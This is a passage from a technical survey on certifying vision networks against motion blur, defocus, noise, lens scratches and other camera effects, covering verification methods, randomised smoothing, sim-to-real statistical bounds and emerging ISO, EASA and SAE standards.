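Brückner and Lomuscio compared their method with a worst-case envelope published by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed in 2022. The envelope lets each pixel take any value between the smallest and largest in its neighbourhood, independently of the other pixels. In the example, the middle pixel could be anything from 0 to 90. A successful proof would cover every kernel of that size with non-negative weights that sum to 1, but on these networks verification with the envelope never succeeded, even for 3 × 3 kernels. The verifier nearly always found a picture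 within the ranges that fooled the network, although a single kernel may not be able to produce that picture.

The one-parameter method has a gap too, because it doesn't cover steady camera movements shorter than the full kernel. With a 9-pixel motion kernel, t = 0.5 gives an even mixture of the sharp image and the fully blurred one. A camera produces this mixture if it pauses halfway along its path for half the exposure, but not if it moves steadily over 5 pixels. An assessor could cover steady movements with a chain of proofs, in each of which t runs from one kernel to the next. For example, a centred line of length L between 3 and 5 pixels is exactly a mixture of the 3-pixel and 5-pixel kernels, in which the longer one has a share of 5(L − 3)/(2L). Four such proofs, ending at 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels, would cover every length up to 9 in one direction.

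### Training networks for blur

The errors in these tests are real, so a tighter proof wouldn't remove them. The network itself has to improve. *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (July 2026) addresses this problem. Its main example is motion blur from a shaking camera, which it describes as an obstacle to using vision models in critical applications.

Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set at every training step, then adjusts the network to reduce the largest loss the bounds allow. When the perturbation set is a pixel ball, the bounds can widen in thousands of directions at once, and the trained network often loses much of its accuracy on clean images. Blur strength is a single number, so the bounds start much tighter and accuracy should drop less. Huang and colleagues used a similar training method for a robot arm with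 a displaced camera.

### Free kernels and noise together

A shaking camera rarely moves in a straight line, and its sensor adds noise to the blurred picture. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues model both effects in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*. They give each weight in the blur kernel its own range, so the kernel can take many shapes, and then let every pixel change by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both changes are linear for a fixed image, so they again fit into a layer in front of the network.

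On five networks and horizontal motion blur, one of the verifiers produced these results for 300 cases:

| Changes allowed | Proved | Error found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel of variable strength | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Free kernel weights | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Free kernel weights and pixel changes | 50 | 206 | 44 |

A network that passes a blur test may fail when small pixel changes accompany the blur. This is good evidence against adding up separate certificates for blur and noise, but the danger from an ordinary camera is smaller than the 206 errors suggest. In the paper's example for blur at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, 11 kernel weights each vary between 0 and 1/5, so their sum can be anything from 0 to 2.2. Blur preserves brightness only if the weights sum to 1, so some of the permitted kernels would turn the picture black or more than double its brightness. An assessor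 could require the weights to sum to 1, which is a linear condition, but the layer as described uses only a separate range for each weight.

The pixel changes are also chosen for the worst case. A limit of 0.04 covers random noise with a standard deviation of about 2 levels out of 255, but it also covers patterns that only an optimiser would find. Averaging over random draws is a fairer test for sensor noise.

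Kernels are also harder to verify when their weights can vary freely. In another test, Duong and colleagues used kernels of arbitrary shape and let a growing share of the weights vary. With a limit of 30 seconds per case, the verifier left 87 of 300 cases undecided when 20% of the weights could vary, and 168 when all of them could. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) extends verification to a wider class of coordinated changes, including other filters. These changes also need a precise description to keep the bounds tight.

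### What smoothing achieves

Randomised smoothing handles Gaussian blur exactly, because the squared widths of successive blurs add. The smoothed classifier blurs its input by a random amount before each vote. A squared width can't be negative, so a Gaussian distribution doesn't suit it, but the general theorem by Li and colleagues also allows an exponential one.

Suppose this distribution has mean m, and the leading label has a share of at least a. If the image already contains extra blur of squared width u, the whole distribution moves up by u. At every squared width above u, the probability density is then e^(u/m) times what it was. The other labels together started with at most 1 − a, so they can now reach at most e^(u/m) · (1 − a). The leading label keeps its majority as long as this is below one half, which means

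u < m · ln( 1 / (2(1 − a)) )

With m = 4 and a = 0.99, the certificate covers squared widths up to 15.6, or a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of almost 4 pixels. At 99% confidence, even 1,000 unanimous votes certify squared widths only up to about 4.7m. The drawback is that the classifier always works on images with extra blur. With m = 4, this blur typically has a standard deviation of 2 pixels, which may erase the digits on a small speed-limit sign.

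Motion blur and defocus don't add up in this way. Applying two straight-line blurs of equal length gives a kernel that peaks in the middle, and applying two disc blurs doesn't give a larger disc. Hao and colleagues train a second network to approximate such effects, but their guarantee depends on a bound on that network's error.

Combining ordinary pixel smoothing with the one-parameter formula would avoid the imitation. The Euclidean distance between two images with strengths t and t′ is |t − t′| · ‖I ∗ P − I‖. Suppose full blur changes the values in a 224 × 224 colour image by a root mean square of 0.05. The line from the sharp image to the blurred one is then 19.4 units long. If the smoothed classifier gives the right label with a certified radius of 0.5 at 20 evenly spaced points, the certified balls cover the whole line. This would work for any kernel and needs no access to the network's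 internals.

### Light adds up before the tone curve

The kernel proofs and the smoothing formula treat blur as acting on the stored pixel values, but a lens or a moving camera averages light before the camera applies its tone curve.

When a pixel covers equal areas of black and white, the average light level is 0.5, which a tone curve of 2.2 stores as 0.5^(1/2.2) ≈ 0.73. Averaging the stored values of 0 and 1 instead gives 0.5. The difference is about 0.23, or 59 levels out of 255, far more than the pixel changes of 0.04 in the combined test. In the earlier example with stored values of 0, 90 and 30, averaging the light gives a middle pixel of about 57 instead of 40.

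The true image may therefore lie outside the certified set. Take two pixels on either side of a sharp edge, one black and one white, and suppose that full blur mixes them equally. The one-parameter formula gives them the values t/2 and 1 − t/2. In the camera, both end up at 0.73, which requires t = 0.54 for the white pixel and t = 1.46 for the black one. No single value of t produces both, so a proof for every t from 0 to 1 is correct for the set it states but doesn't cover the blur in this picture.

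Very bright lights make the error larger. A headlight may send 20 times as much light as the sensor can record. If motion spreads that light over 9 pixels, each receives more than twice the maximum, and the camera stores a white streak. But a sharp picture stores the headlight as 1, the maximum value, so blurring that picture gives a dark grey streak with a value of 0.11.

Robustness tests often use the same shortcut. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies horizontal motion kernels of 15 to 34 pixels directly to images from driving data sets. Blurring a stored image also smooths the noise already in it, whereas the noise in a real blurred photograph arises after the lens and stays sharp. *Moment-Reenacting* (2026) simulates low light by applying random tone changes and noise to clean rolling-shutter frames, but in a camera the noise arises before the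 processing. A network could respond to either difference.

The correction is simple if the assessor has the original light levels. Let s be the sharp image in units of light and T the tone curve. The stored image is then

T( s + t · (s ∗ P − s) )

The formula inside the brackets is still linear in t. Only the curve T is new, and straight lines can enclose it closely. For a pixel whose light level runs from 0.1 to 0.5, the line joining the ends of the curve is at most 0.04 below it, and dividing the range into ten parts reduces this gap to less than 0.002. Verifying blur applied to light levels should therefore be only a little harder than verifying blur applied to stored pixel values.

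The larger obstacle is that most test collections contain processed images from unknown cameras. An assessor can reverse a known tone curve, but cannot recover how bright a headlight was if it saturated the sensor. Raw sensor files or a renderer that works in units of light would solve most of this problem.

### Attacks on the lens and on image stabilisation

An attacker can also exploit these steps. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* studies networks that estimate distance from a single camera. In recorded driving scenes from the public nuScenes dataset, simulated streaks from a scratch made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. The streaks also affected networks that detect vehicles in three dimensions, and tests with real acrylic and glass covers also produced large distance errors.

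A scratch in effect gives the point-spread function a long, faint tail, which shows up as a streak only when a bright, compact light such as a headlight shines through the damaged area. A proof based on blurring stored pixels would miss most of this effect, because the stored picture doesn't contain the headlight's true brightness. A patch certificate could in principle cover a narrow streak if the rest of the image stayed the same, but the patch methods described earlier certify labels, not distances.

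A second sensor doesn't necessarily compensate for a bad image. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems that combine a camera with radar. They simulated eight changes to the camera image, including an extra lens that enlarges or shrinks part of the picture and four kinds of motion blur, which earlier research had linked to interference with image stabilisation. At moderate strengths, these changes severely degraded both object detection and distance estimates. Changes to the radar data had smaller effects, probably because the systems rely mainly on the dense camera image.

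In two of the four kinds of motion blur, radial and rotational, the smear varies across the picture. The one-parameter formula could cover these too, since it needs only the sharp image and the fully blurred one. The extra lens moves parts of the picture instead of averaging them, so certifying against it requires the methods used for lens distortion and camera movement.

Blur can also cause errors that persist after the blurred frames have passed. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that follow many objects through a video and carry a memory of each one from frame to frame. Besides ordinary pixel changes, they simulated blur from vibration and the coloured stripes that electromagnetic interference can leave in an image. In the worst cases, a standard tracking score fell by about 30 points, and the systems confused one object with another more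 than ten times as often. These figures cover all the attacks, so the effect of blur alone may be smaller. A certificate for single frames doesn't cover errors that persist across frames.

In a two-level claim, the attacker chooses the strength and direction of any blur they cause, as well as the position of a scratch. Ordinary vibration from a rough road is one of the conditions that vary by chance.

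### Why the steps are hard to certify together

Each step has a workable model, but the steps interact. Defocus depends on distance, so each surface needs its own blur kernel. At the edge of a near object, blur also mixes in light from the background just behind it. A sharp photograph doesn't contain that light, so the assessor needs a three-dimensional scene. A renderer can produce the right picture by averaging pinhole views from many points across the lens opening, but a verifier then has to bound all those views together.

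Noise depends on the light that reaches each pixel, and that light depends on the camera pose and the blur. A verifier that computes the noise limits separately from pose and blur has to use the brightest case for every pixel. Automatic exposure adds another dependency, because a headlight entering the picture may darken everything else.

Bound propagation also needs the formulas of the processing software, which are often secret and may change with an update. Even with the complete formulas, the bounds widen at each step. For example, a dark grey pixel's light level might lie between 0.05 and 0.06 over a small range of poses. The tone curve stores these levels as 0.256 and 0.278, a range 0.02 wide. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.004, cut off at 5.4 standard deviations, widens the stored range to 0.12. The JPEG limit of 35 levels in each direction widens it to 0.40. Each bound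 is sound, but a network would have to tolerate changes of up to 0.2 in either direction at every such pixel, five times the limit in the combined test of blur and pixel changes.

### Learned camera models

One way around the missing formulas is to train a network to imitate the camera and verify it together with the vision network. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) does this for an airborne system that detects wildfires with infrared cameras. From far away, a new fire is smaller than a pixel, so its appearance depends almost entirely on how the lens spreads its light over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The spread differs slightly between cameras of the same model because of manufacturing tolerances.

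The manufacturer supplied a function that computes the patch from the fire's position within the pixel and the camera's blur. Existing verifiers can't process that function, so the team trained a small network to reproduce it, with the fire's brightness as an additional input. They placed this network in front of the detector and tried to prove that the detector raises an alarm for every position, blur and brightness in the stated ranges.

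Of 2,011 cases, each with a different background, the team proved 548 and found errors in 212. The other 1,251 reached the four-hour time limit. A successful proof took an average of 2.2 hours, while finding an error took 44 seconds. The detector had only about 92,000 parameters and received crops of 25 × 25 pixels. A simpler test checked whether a brighter fire could ever lower the detector's confidence. With brightness as the only variable, the verifier settled all 2,011 cases in about five minutes or less each, proving 1,134 and finding errors in 877.

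The proofs apply to the imitation network. Refaeli and colleagues found that its errors on separate test data stayed below the sensor's noise level, but they didn't prove this for every input and plan to verify the network in future work. Such a proof looks feasible because the network has only four inputs. An assessor could compare the network with the function it imitates on a fine grid, then use a limit on how fast each can change to bound the error between grid points, much as the Lipschitz method does for camera movements. The assessor would then add the largest possible error to each of the 25 pixels before they enter the detector. This approach wouldn't extend to a full processing program, which has millions of inputs.

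### Choosing between sampling, envelopes and learned models

Calibrated sampling is the only option here that covers the whole chain today. The assessor measures the camera's blur, distortion and noise in a laboratory, draws values from the measured distributions for each rendered scene, and passes the simulated sensor data through the manufacturer's software, whose formulas can stay secret. The extra steps don't raise the number of trials needed. But the result doesn't cover a camera that someone deliberately vibrates or scratches. The assessor also learns little from one camera about the differences between units, which were the reason for the blur parameter in the wildfire system.

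A worst-case envelope needs the least knowledge of the camera. If a manufacturer guarantees that its software never changes a pixel by more than a given amount, an assessor can use that limit without knowing the software's formulas. An envelope alone is usually too loose, as the failure of the 2022 method shows. It is more useful as a margin around a good model, covering only the camera behaviour that the model gets wrong. The margin has to be small, since pixel changes of 0.04 together with free kernels left only 50 of 300 cases provable.

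A learned model is tighter than an envelope and allows a worst-case proof, whereas sampling gives an average. It suits a small, well-measured part of the camera, such as the lens, and needs a separate margin for its error.

An assessor could also combine these options. To certify a camera against deliberate vibration, the assessor could draw the scene, weather and lighting at random, then prove that the label is correct for every blur strength in each scene. To include noise, the assessor would draw one random number g per pixel. The noise is then √(ks + σ²) · g, a known function of the blur strength, so the proof still has one parameter. If 4,600 scenes all pass, then at 99% confidence at most 1 scene in 1,000 contains a blur strength that causes an error. The processing would have to be simple enough to encode, or have a guaranteed limit.

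ResNet-18 needed roughly three minutes per image for a 3 × 3 box blur, so 4,600 proofs would take about ten days on one machine. That network would fail almost at once, because some strength of that blur caused an error on 18 of the 50 images. A network therefore has to be trained for blur before it can get a certificate of this kind.

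## Does a guarantee earned in simulation hold in the world?

A rendered scene can differ from a real one in blur, noise and image processing, and it can also have wrong materials, missing objects or unrealistic weather. Any of these can contribute to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the world. Researchers disagree about how far a certificate has to account for this gap.

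Most of the proofs described so far take the scene as given. Hu and colleagues call their point cloud an oracle, and Ji and colleagues assume that a reconstructed scene matches reality, so they guarantee a correct label only if the scene is right. Such a result can still expose errors and help an assessor compare two networks. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note growing evidence that simulated and real performance correlate well across many robot tasks. But they still treat physical trials as the gold standard for measuring how often a robot will succeed, because errors in simulated lighting, texture or friction can bias any bound that comes only from simulation.

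### Wrong images and wrong frequencies

A simulated failure rate can be wrong because the renderer draws a condition incorrectly. For example, it may make a wet sign too dull, so the network reads the rendered sign correctly but misreads the photograph. Even if every image is perfect, the rate can be wrong because the assessor's distribution D makes wet signs too rare. The TaxiNet failure rate similarly depended on the share of dark images, and a better renderer wouldn't show which share is right.

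An assessor can look for image errors by running matched trials, in which they photograph a real condition, render the same condition and compare the system's answers to the two images. If the assessor draws the conditions from D, however, these trials don't test whether D is realistic. Testing that requires weather records, driving logs or other data on what the system will encounter.

### What 100 matched trials can show

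Let S mean that the system fails on the render, and R that it fails on the photograph of the same condition. Every real failure either also occurs in the render or counts as a disagreement, so

P(R) ≤ P(S) + P(S and R disagree)

Renders are quick to produce, so the assessor can run enough of them to put a very low upper bound on P(S). With 4,600 error-free renders, P(S) is at most 0.1% at 99% confidence. The chance of disagreement is harder to bound because measuring it requires physical trials. If 100 matched trials produce no disagreement, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 2.95% at 95% confidence. The bound on the real failure probability is then 3.05%, nearly all of it from the matched trials. Confidence in this total is 94%, because the first bound has a 1% chance of being wrong and the second has a 5% chance.

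If the system passed all 100 rendered trials and the photographs always agreed, the renders add nothing, because the system also passed 100 physical trials, which by themselves support a bound of 2.95%. Reducing the disagreement term to 0.1% would take about 3,000 matched trials, and 3,000 error-free physical trials would support a bound of 0.1% without any renders.

The inequality is more useful when failures are common. Suppose the system fails on 20 of the 100 photographs, on the 20 matching renders, and on 20% of 10,000 further renders. At 95% confidence, the photographs alone give an upper bound of about 28% on the failure rate, and combining them with the renders lowers it to about 24%.

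Both terms also have to refer to the same distribution, and the total needs the usual correction if conditions in service differ from D.

### Assuming the size of the gap

An assessor can avoid physical trials by assuming a limit on the gap. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, start from bounds that are valid if the simulator reproduces the robot's behaviour exactly. For an imperfect simulator, they assume that

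real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + g

where g is a number the user picks. The Clopper–Pearson bound then rises by g. With 4,600 error-free renders and an assumed gap of two percentage points, the result is 2.1%.

Their formulas also show how much confidence an assessor loses by ignoring the gap between simulated and real failure rates. Suppose a system fails in 0.05% of renders and 0.15% of real conditions. An assessor who computes a 99% upper bound from 4,600 renders will get a bound below the real failure rate about a third of the time. The real confidence level is therefore about 67%, although the two failure rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

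Vincent and colleagues tested the corrected bounds on a simulated four-legged robot, changing the noise in its starting position to represent reality. Whenever the actual gap was no larger than the assumed one, the bounds held at least as often as promised. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how to choose g for a real camera, which the team acknowledges may be difficult. An assessor who sets g from 100 matched trials still faces the 3% limit.

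### Correcting simulation with paired trials

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, measures the gap and corrects for it. It runs a small number n of paired trials, which are matched trials with a score between 0 and 1, and a larger number N of additional simulations. If Y is the real score and f the simulated one, the estimate of average real performance is

(average of f over all n + N simulations) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs)

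If simulated scores average 0.80 but real scores average 0.10 lower in the paired trials, the estimate is 0.70. A further calculation gives an interval around this estimate that is valid for a finite number of trials, even if the simulator is inaccurate.

Extra simulations narrow the interval only up to a point, because the average of Y − f, the real score minus the simulated one, still comes from n pairs. If real and simulated scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of Y − f is 2(1 − ρ) times that of Y. Simulation therefore helps only if ρ is above one half.

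In the experiments, simulation saved more physical trials when its results correlated more closely with real ones. The team tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They copied the camera calibration into the simulator, scanned the background, and tuned the lighting until the robot did as well in simulation as possible. For a control policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation was 0.72. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 additional simulations, the 90% interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Matching that width without simulation would have taken over 25% more physical trials, by the team's measure. For a more general policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the team left out the hardest of π0's four starting positions,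 the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit.

The guarantee also assumes that the paired and additional trials come from the same distribution of objects. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models existed, so Badithela and colleagues took the additional objects from a separate simulation library and removed those unlike anything in the real set. Any remaining difference between the two sets is another case of wrong frequencies and could bias the result.

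Pairing would take a lot of work for a traffic sign, since the assessor would have to measure the sun, the clouds, the camera pose and the dirt on the sign before rendering each photograph. It would also save few physical trials, proportionally, when failures are rare. The experiments didn't test that case, but even if a saving of a quarter carried over to it, 3,000 trials would become 2,250.

### Betting on real outcomes

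*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) removes the need for pairs. It uses simulators to predict the results of real trials and counts only the real results as evidence.

The method tests every possible value μ of the average, such as a failure rate of 10%, by betting against it. For each μ, the bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before trial t, the bettor chooses a stake λₜ, and after the outcome yₜ the wealth becomes

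Mₜ(μ) = Mₜ₋₁(μ) · [ 1 + λₜ(μ) · (yₜ − μ) ]

The method rejects a value μ once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at 95% confidence. The certificate is the range of values the method hasn't rejected.

With μ = 0.1 and a stake of −1, the bettor is betting that failures are rarer than 10%. A trial without a failure (y = 0) multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and a failure (y = 1) multiplies it by 0.1. If the failure rate really is 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. If the system never fails, the wealth passes 20 after 32 trials and the method rejects a failure rate of 10%.

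The simulators only set the stake. Each one supplies a mean and a variance for the outcome, and the method averages them with weights that favour the simulators whose predictions have been best so far. If m and v are the weighted averages, the stake is proportional to

(m − μ) / ( v + (m − μ)² )

with limits that keep the wealth positive. The further the simulators' prediction is from μ, the more clearly the sign of the stake shows which way to bet.

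The guarantee holds however poor the simulators are. When μ is the true average, yₜ − μ averages zero, so any stake chosen before the trial leaves the expected wealth unchanged. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Poor simulators lead to losing bets against false values, so those values stay in the certificate longer and make it wider. The inequality covers all trials at once, so an assessor may check the result after each trial and stop at any time, which the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't allow.

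Chen and Weng report certificates 51.6% narrower on average than those of nine comparison methods, with a spread of 16 percentage points. The reduction was about 32% with at most 30 trials and 10% with at most ten. The tests used artificial data, a humanoid robot following joystick commands, a mobile robot arm aiming at small targets, and a four-legged robot hit by a pendulum.

These gains provide little evidence about whether realistic simulation helps. For the mobile arm and the four-legged robot, the team replayed recorded results and had no matching simulators, so it used sets of artificial distributions, the largest with 756 members. For the humanoid, three variants of a physics simulation did about as well overall as the much larger artificial sets, and better in the early trials. Much of the benefit may therefore come from betting with a wide range of plausible means and variances.

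The 3% limit also applies to betting. To keep the wealth from going negative, the stake can't go below −1/(1 − μ), so a trial without a failure multiplies the wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ). After 100 such trials, the wealth can't reach 20 for any μ below 2.95%, the Clopper–Pearson bound, even with perfect simulators. Most of the robot tests measured tracking errors, distances or search times, which give more information per trial than a pass or a fail.

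*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a similar betting test to decide whether a control policy trained in simulation is safe to deploy. The test takes real runs of the policy already in use and weights the penalties in each run by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. A poor simulator can mean that more real data is needed, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, which covers an unlimited series of updates. A network that only reads signs is easier to test this way, because developers can run a new version on recorded images, as long as its answers wouldn't have changed what the camera saw.

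All these methods bound an average or a failure probability, not the worst case. An assessor could print one sticker, photograph it in random weather and bound how often it fools the system. For the two-level claim, the assessor would have to repeat this for every sticker on a list, so testing 1,000 stickers with 100 photographs each would take 100,000 physical trials.

### A trial on a real robot arm

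The methods for combining real and simulated trials come from robot control. For vision certificates, the closest physical test is a small trial of camera motion smoothing, which classifies many randomly moved views and takes a vote. Hu and colleagues mounted a camera on the hand of a robot arm and trained a ResNet-50 on 2,500 photographs of each of six objects. They tested it from 114 new camera poses, 19 per object. The network classified 83.3% of these views correctly when the camera was not displaced.

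For each pose, the team tried ten displacements of up to 1.25 cm along each axis or 2.5 degrees about it. The table shows the share of poses at which all ten answers were right.

| Camera movement | Network alone | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Up or down | 78.1% | 81.6% |
| Towards or away from the object | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| Pitch | 77.1% | 77.2% |
| Yaw | 74.6% | 75.4% |
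| Roll | 82.5% | 83.3% |

The gains range from 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points. Each pose accounts for 0.9 points, so the largest gain equals four poses and the smallest is probably a rounding difference.

The team did not certify the smoothed classifier on the real arm. It used only ten views per answer, and even if all ten labels matched, they would certify a shift of at most 0.2 cm at 99% confidence. The trial can't show whether a certificate from simulation holds in reality, because the team trained and tested the network on real photographs and computed no certificate to compare them with.

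A physical certificate without a renderer looks feasible, though. The smoothing proof requires two camera movements in a row to give the same view as the equivalent single movement, and a real camera in a still scene meets this requirement apart from small positioning errors. The arm could take 1,000 photographs at random positions around each pose, or 114,000 in all, which would take about 32 hours at one photograph a second. The certificate would cover only those objects in that room and light, but it would have no sim-to-real gap.

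### Checking a verified model against new data

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifying a model of the system and then measuring how well that model fits the environment where the system will operate.

One method divides the system's possible states into small cells, such as ranges of position and speed. For each cell, it counts how often the vision network's estimate is off by each amount, and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to compute a confidence interval for the probability of each error. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of a safe run across all error probabilities within these intervals. For a new environment, the method uses fresh data to calculate the probability that the error rates there lie within the same intervals. The resulting guarantee consists of the probability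 that the new environment fits the model and a minimum probability of safety if it does.

Wider ranges make a fit more likely but lower the guaranteed safety. In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. It succeeded in every run in the original environment, but the guaranteed minimum was only 58%. The estimated probability of a fit was between 65% and 78% for four new data sets from the same environment, and zero for ten environments with a large constant error in the position estimates. In those ten, the agent succeeded in at most 50.5% of runs. The team left smaller errors out of the comparison because it couldn't tell whether those environments should count as different.

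The probability of a fit is the median over all the cells. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some cells had too little data for a reliable figure, but it is a poor choice against attacks. A sticker on one sign affects only the cells from which the camera can see that sign, so the median could stay the same while the system fails at that junction. The lowest value would be safer but would require enough data in every cell. The team tested the method only in simulation, including on a toy car whose network estimates its position from noisy pictures.

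Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the size of the gap vary with the system's state x and the command u it receives. Their gap function γ(x, u) limits how far a simple mathematical model's prediction of the next state can be from the simulator's average result. To find γ, they run the model and the simulator from a grid of states, fit a function to the differences, and add margins for points off the grid and for the limited number of runs. The controller then has to work for every error that γ allows.

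A small wheeled robot collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs with an earlier version of the method, which ignored randomness in the simulator. With the new version it never collided, although the formal guarantee, about 96%, covers only the robot's average path. Both sides of this gap are computer models, and Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality, leaving real-world measurements to future work.

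A gap function for a camera could support a worst-case claim, which the averaging methods can't. Let s(θ) be the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds every other score in the render of condition θ. Let γ(θ) be a limit on how much this lead can shrink in a photograph of the same condition. If

s(θ) > γ(θ) for all θ in Θ

the system also labels every photograph in the range correctly. An assessor would have to estimate γ from matched trials and limit how fast the gap can change between them. In the robot study those limits came from data, so the guarantee is only as good as the estimates.

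### Trusting a renderer for attacks nobody has tried

Peper and colleagues call it an open question whether radiance fields and Gaussian splats represent real scenes soundly. Attacks make this harder to settle because, if a system passes every rendered test in a range, the only attacks in that range that can still fool it are those the renderer reproduces incorrectly. A renderer that matches 99.9% of ordinary photographs could get all of those attacks wrong.

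An assessor could test whether the renderer misses attacks that work in the world by having a team develop attacks on the physical camera, without access to the renderer, and then rendering the ones that worked. Searching for attacks in the renderer and then printing them would not test this, because that search cannot find attacks that work only in the world. If all 100 of 100 independent successful attacks also worked in the renderer, the assessor could be 95% confident that it misses at most 3% of the successful attacks that this team's methods produce. That bound might not hold for a team with different methods.

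The assessor could also hold back whole types of attack. Developers would calibrate the renderer on matte stickers, freeze it, and predict what happens with reflective film, projected patterns or a scratched lens. Correct predictions for these new types would be better evidence than another thousand tests with stickers. However, even if the predictions were right for ten types out of ten, the 95% upper bound on the share of types the renderer gets wrong would be 26%, and that assumes someone drew the ten at random from all possible types.

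Measurements of light could support a broader claim than either test. A flat sign doesn't reflect light onto itself, so the light from a printed pattern is the sum of the light from its parts. An assessor could measure each ink from many angles and in different light, and check that the renderer predicts the raw sensor values within a known error. The same error limit would then apply to unprinted patterns made with those inks, which are far more numerous than the patterns on any list of stickers. A proof could include this limit as a margin on each pixel, but it would still need a sound model of the camera's processing after the sensor.

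None of this evidence covers physical effects that the renderer leaves out. A renderer that models only steady lamps could match every photograph taken in steady light and still fail to reproduce how the pulsed lamp darkened merged HDR images. A certificate should therefore name the materials and light sources it covers. A patch certificate avoids this problem for stickers in one small region.

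## Standards, and what an assessor can accept without one

An assessor must decide whether a certificate covers the right conditions and whether the evidence is strong enough. In most branches of engineering, a published standard helps answer these questions. Several standards bodies now address the robustness and safety of neural networks, but the texts most relevant to physical attacks are drafts.

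### The ISO/IEC series on robustness

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are producing a series on the robustness of neural networks, numbered 24029. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023), published in July 2023, explains how to select and apply formal methods, which prove robustness mathematically. Part 3 (ISO, 2025) covers statistical methods, including the kind of sampling an assessor does with a renderer. The draft of Part 3 is dated 8 December 2025, and ISO reports that voting on it had closed by June 2026.

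The draft of Part 3 gives changes in lighting and weather as examples of image perturbations. Developers must describe the system's intended domain of use and test its response to perturbations separately, where possible, and in meaningful combinations. The draft also accepts a probability as evidence. The developer sets a critical value in advance, and the system counts as robust if its probability of an error is below that value. The example methods include multi-level splitting, as developed by Webb and colleagues.

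However, the draft sets no confidence level for this comparison. Suppose the limit is one error in 1,000 conditions and a developer renders 100 scenes without an error. The measured error rate is zero, which is below the limit. But at 99% confidence, the upper confidence bound on the error rate is 4.5%, or 45 times the limit. An assessor can compare the limit with this upper bound instead of the measured rate.

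The draft also leaves open when to trust a simulator. It allows developers to generate test data if they document and justify their method. One type of data it describes is pairs that differ only in the property under test, which a renderer can easily produce by drawing the same scene with and without a sticker. But a well-documented renderer can still draw a wet sign incorrectly, and the draft includes no test that compares renders with photographs.

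In a short clause, the draft measures adversarial robustness by how often a model errs when the input changes by no more than a fixed amount. The attack programs it suggests optimise pixel values. The draft therefore has no procedure for an attack that someone carries out in the scene, although it covers attacks on stored images and physical changes that occur by chance.

### Cars and aircraft

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles. It addresses unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs from an AI component, which would include a misread stop sign. Manufacturers have to build a safety argument for their own system, and that argument includes their choice of perturbations, statistical tests and simulators.

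The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply these specifications to the rules for individual areas of aviation. EASA released a proposed third version of the guidance in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

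In a September summary for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) calls for evidence, including robustness testing, that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. One of the suggested questions is whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. The summary doesn't specify a perturbation set, a confidence level or a test for simulators.

One principle in the summary could apply to some renderers, though. If a company relies on an AI-based tool for a safety-related task without independently verifying the output, EASA wants the tool to be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A neural radiance field that supplies the test images arguably fits this description, so an assessor could ask the company either to qualify it or to check its images against photographs.

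SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are writing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Use cases and other supporting material are due in mid-2027. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as a process standard, so it will probably deal more with how to develop and check a system than with how to test it against a particular sticker.

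Companies may also have to satisfy different rules in different places. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace companies, describe the American and European policies and verification methods as complementary but currently different.

### Attacks and chance variation under the EU AI Act

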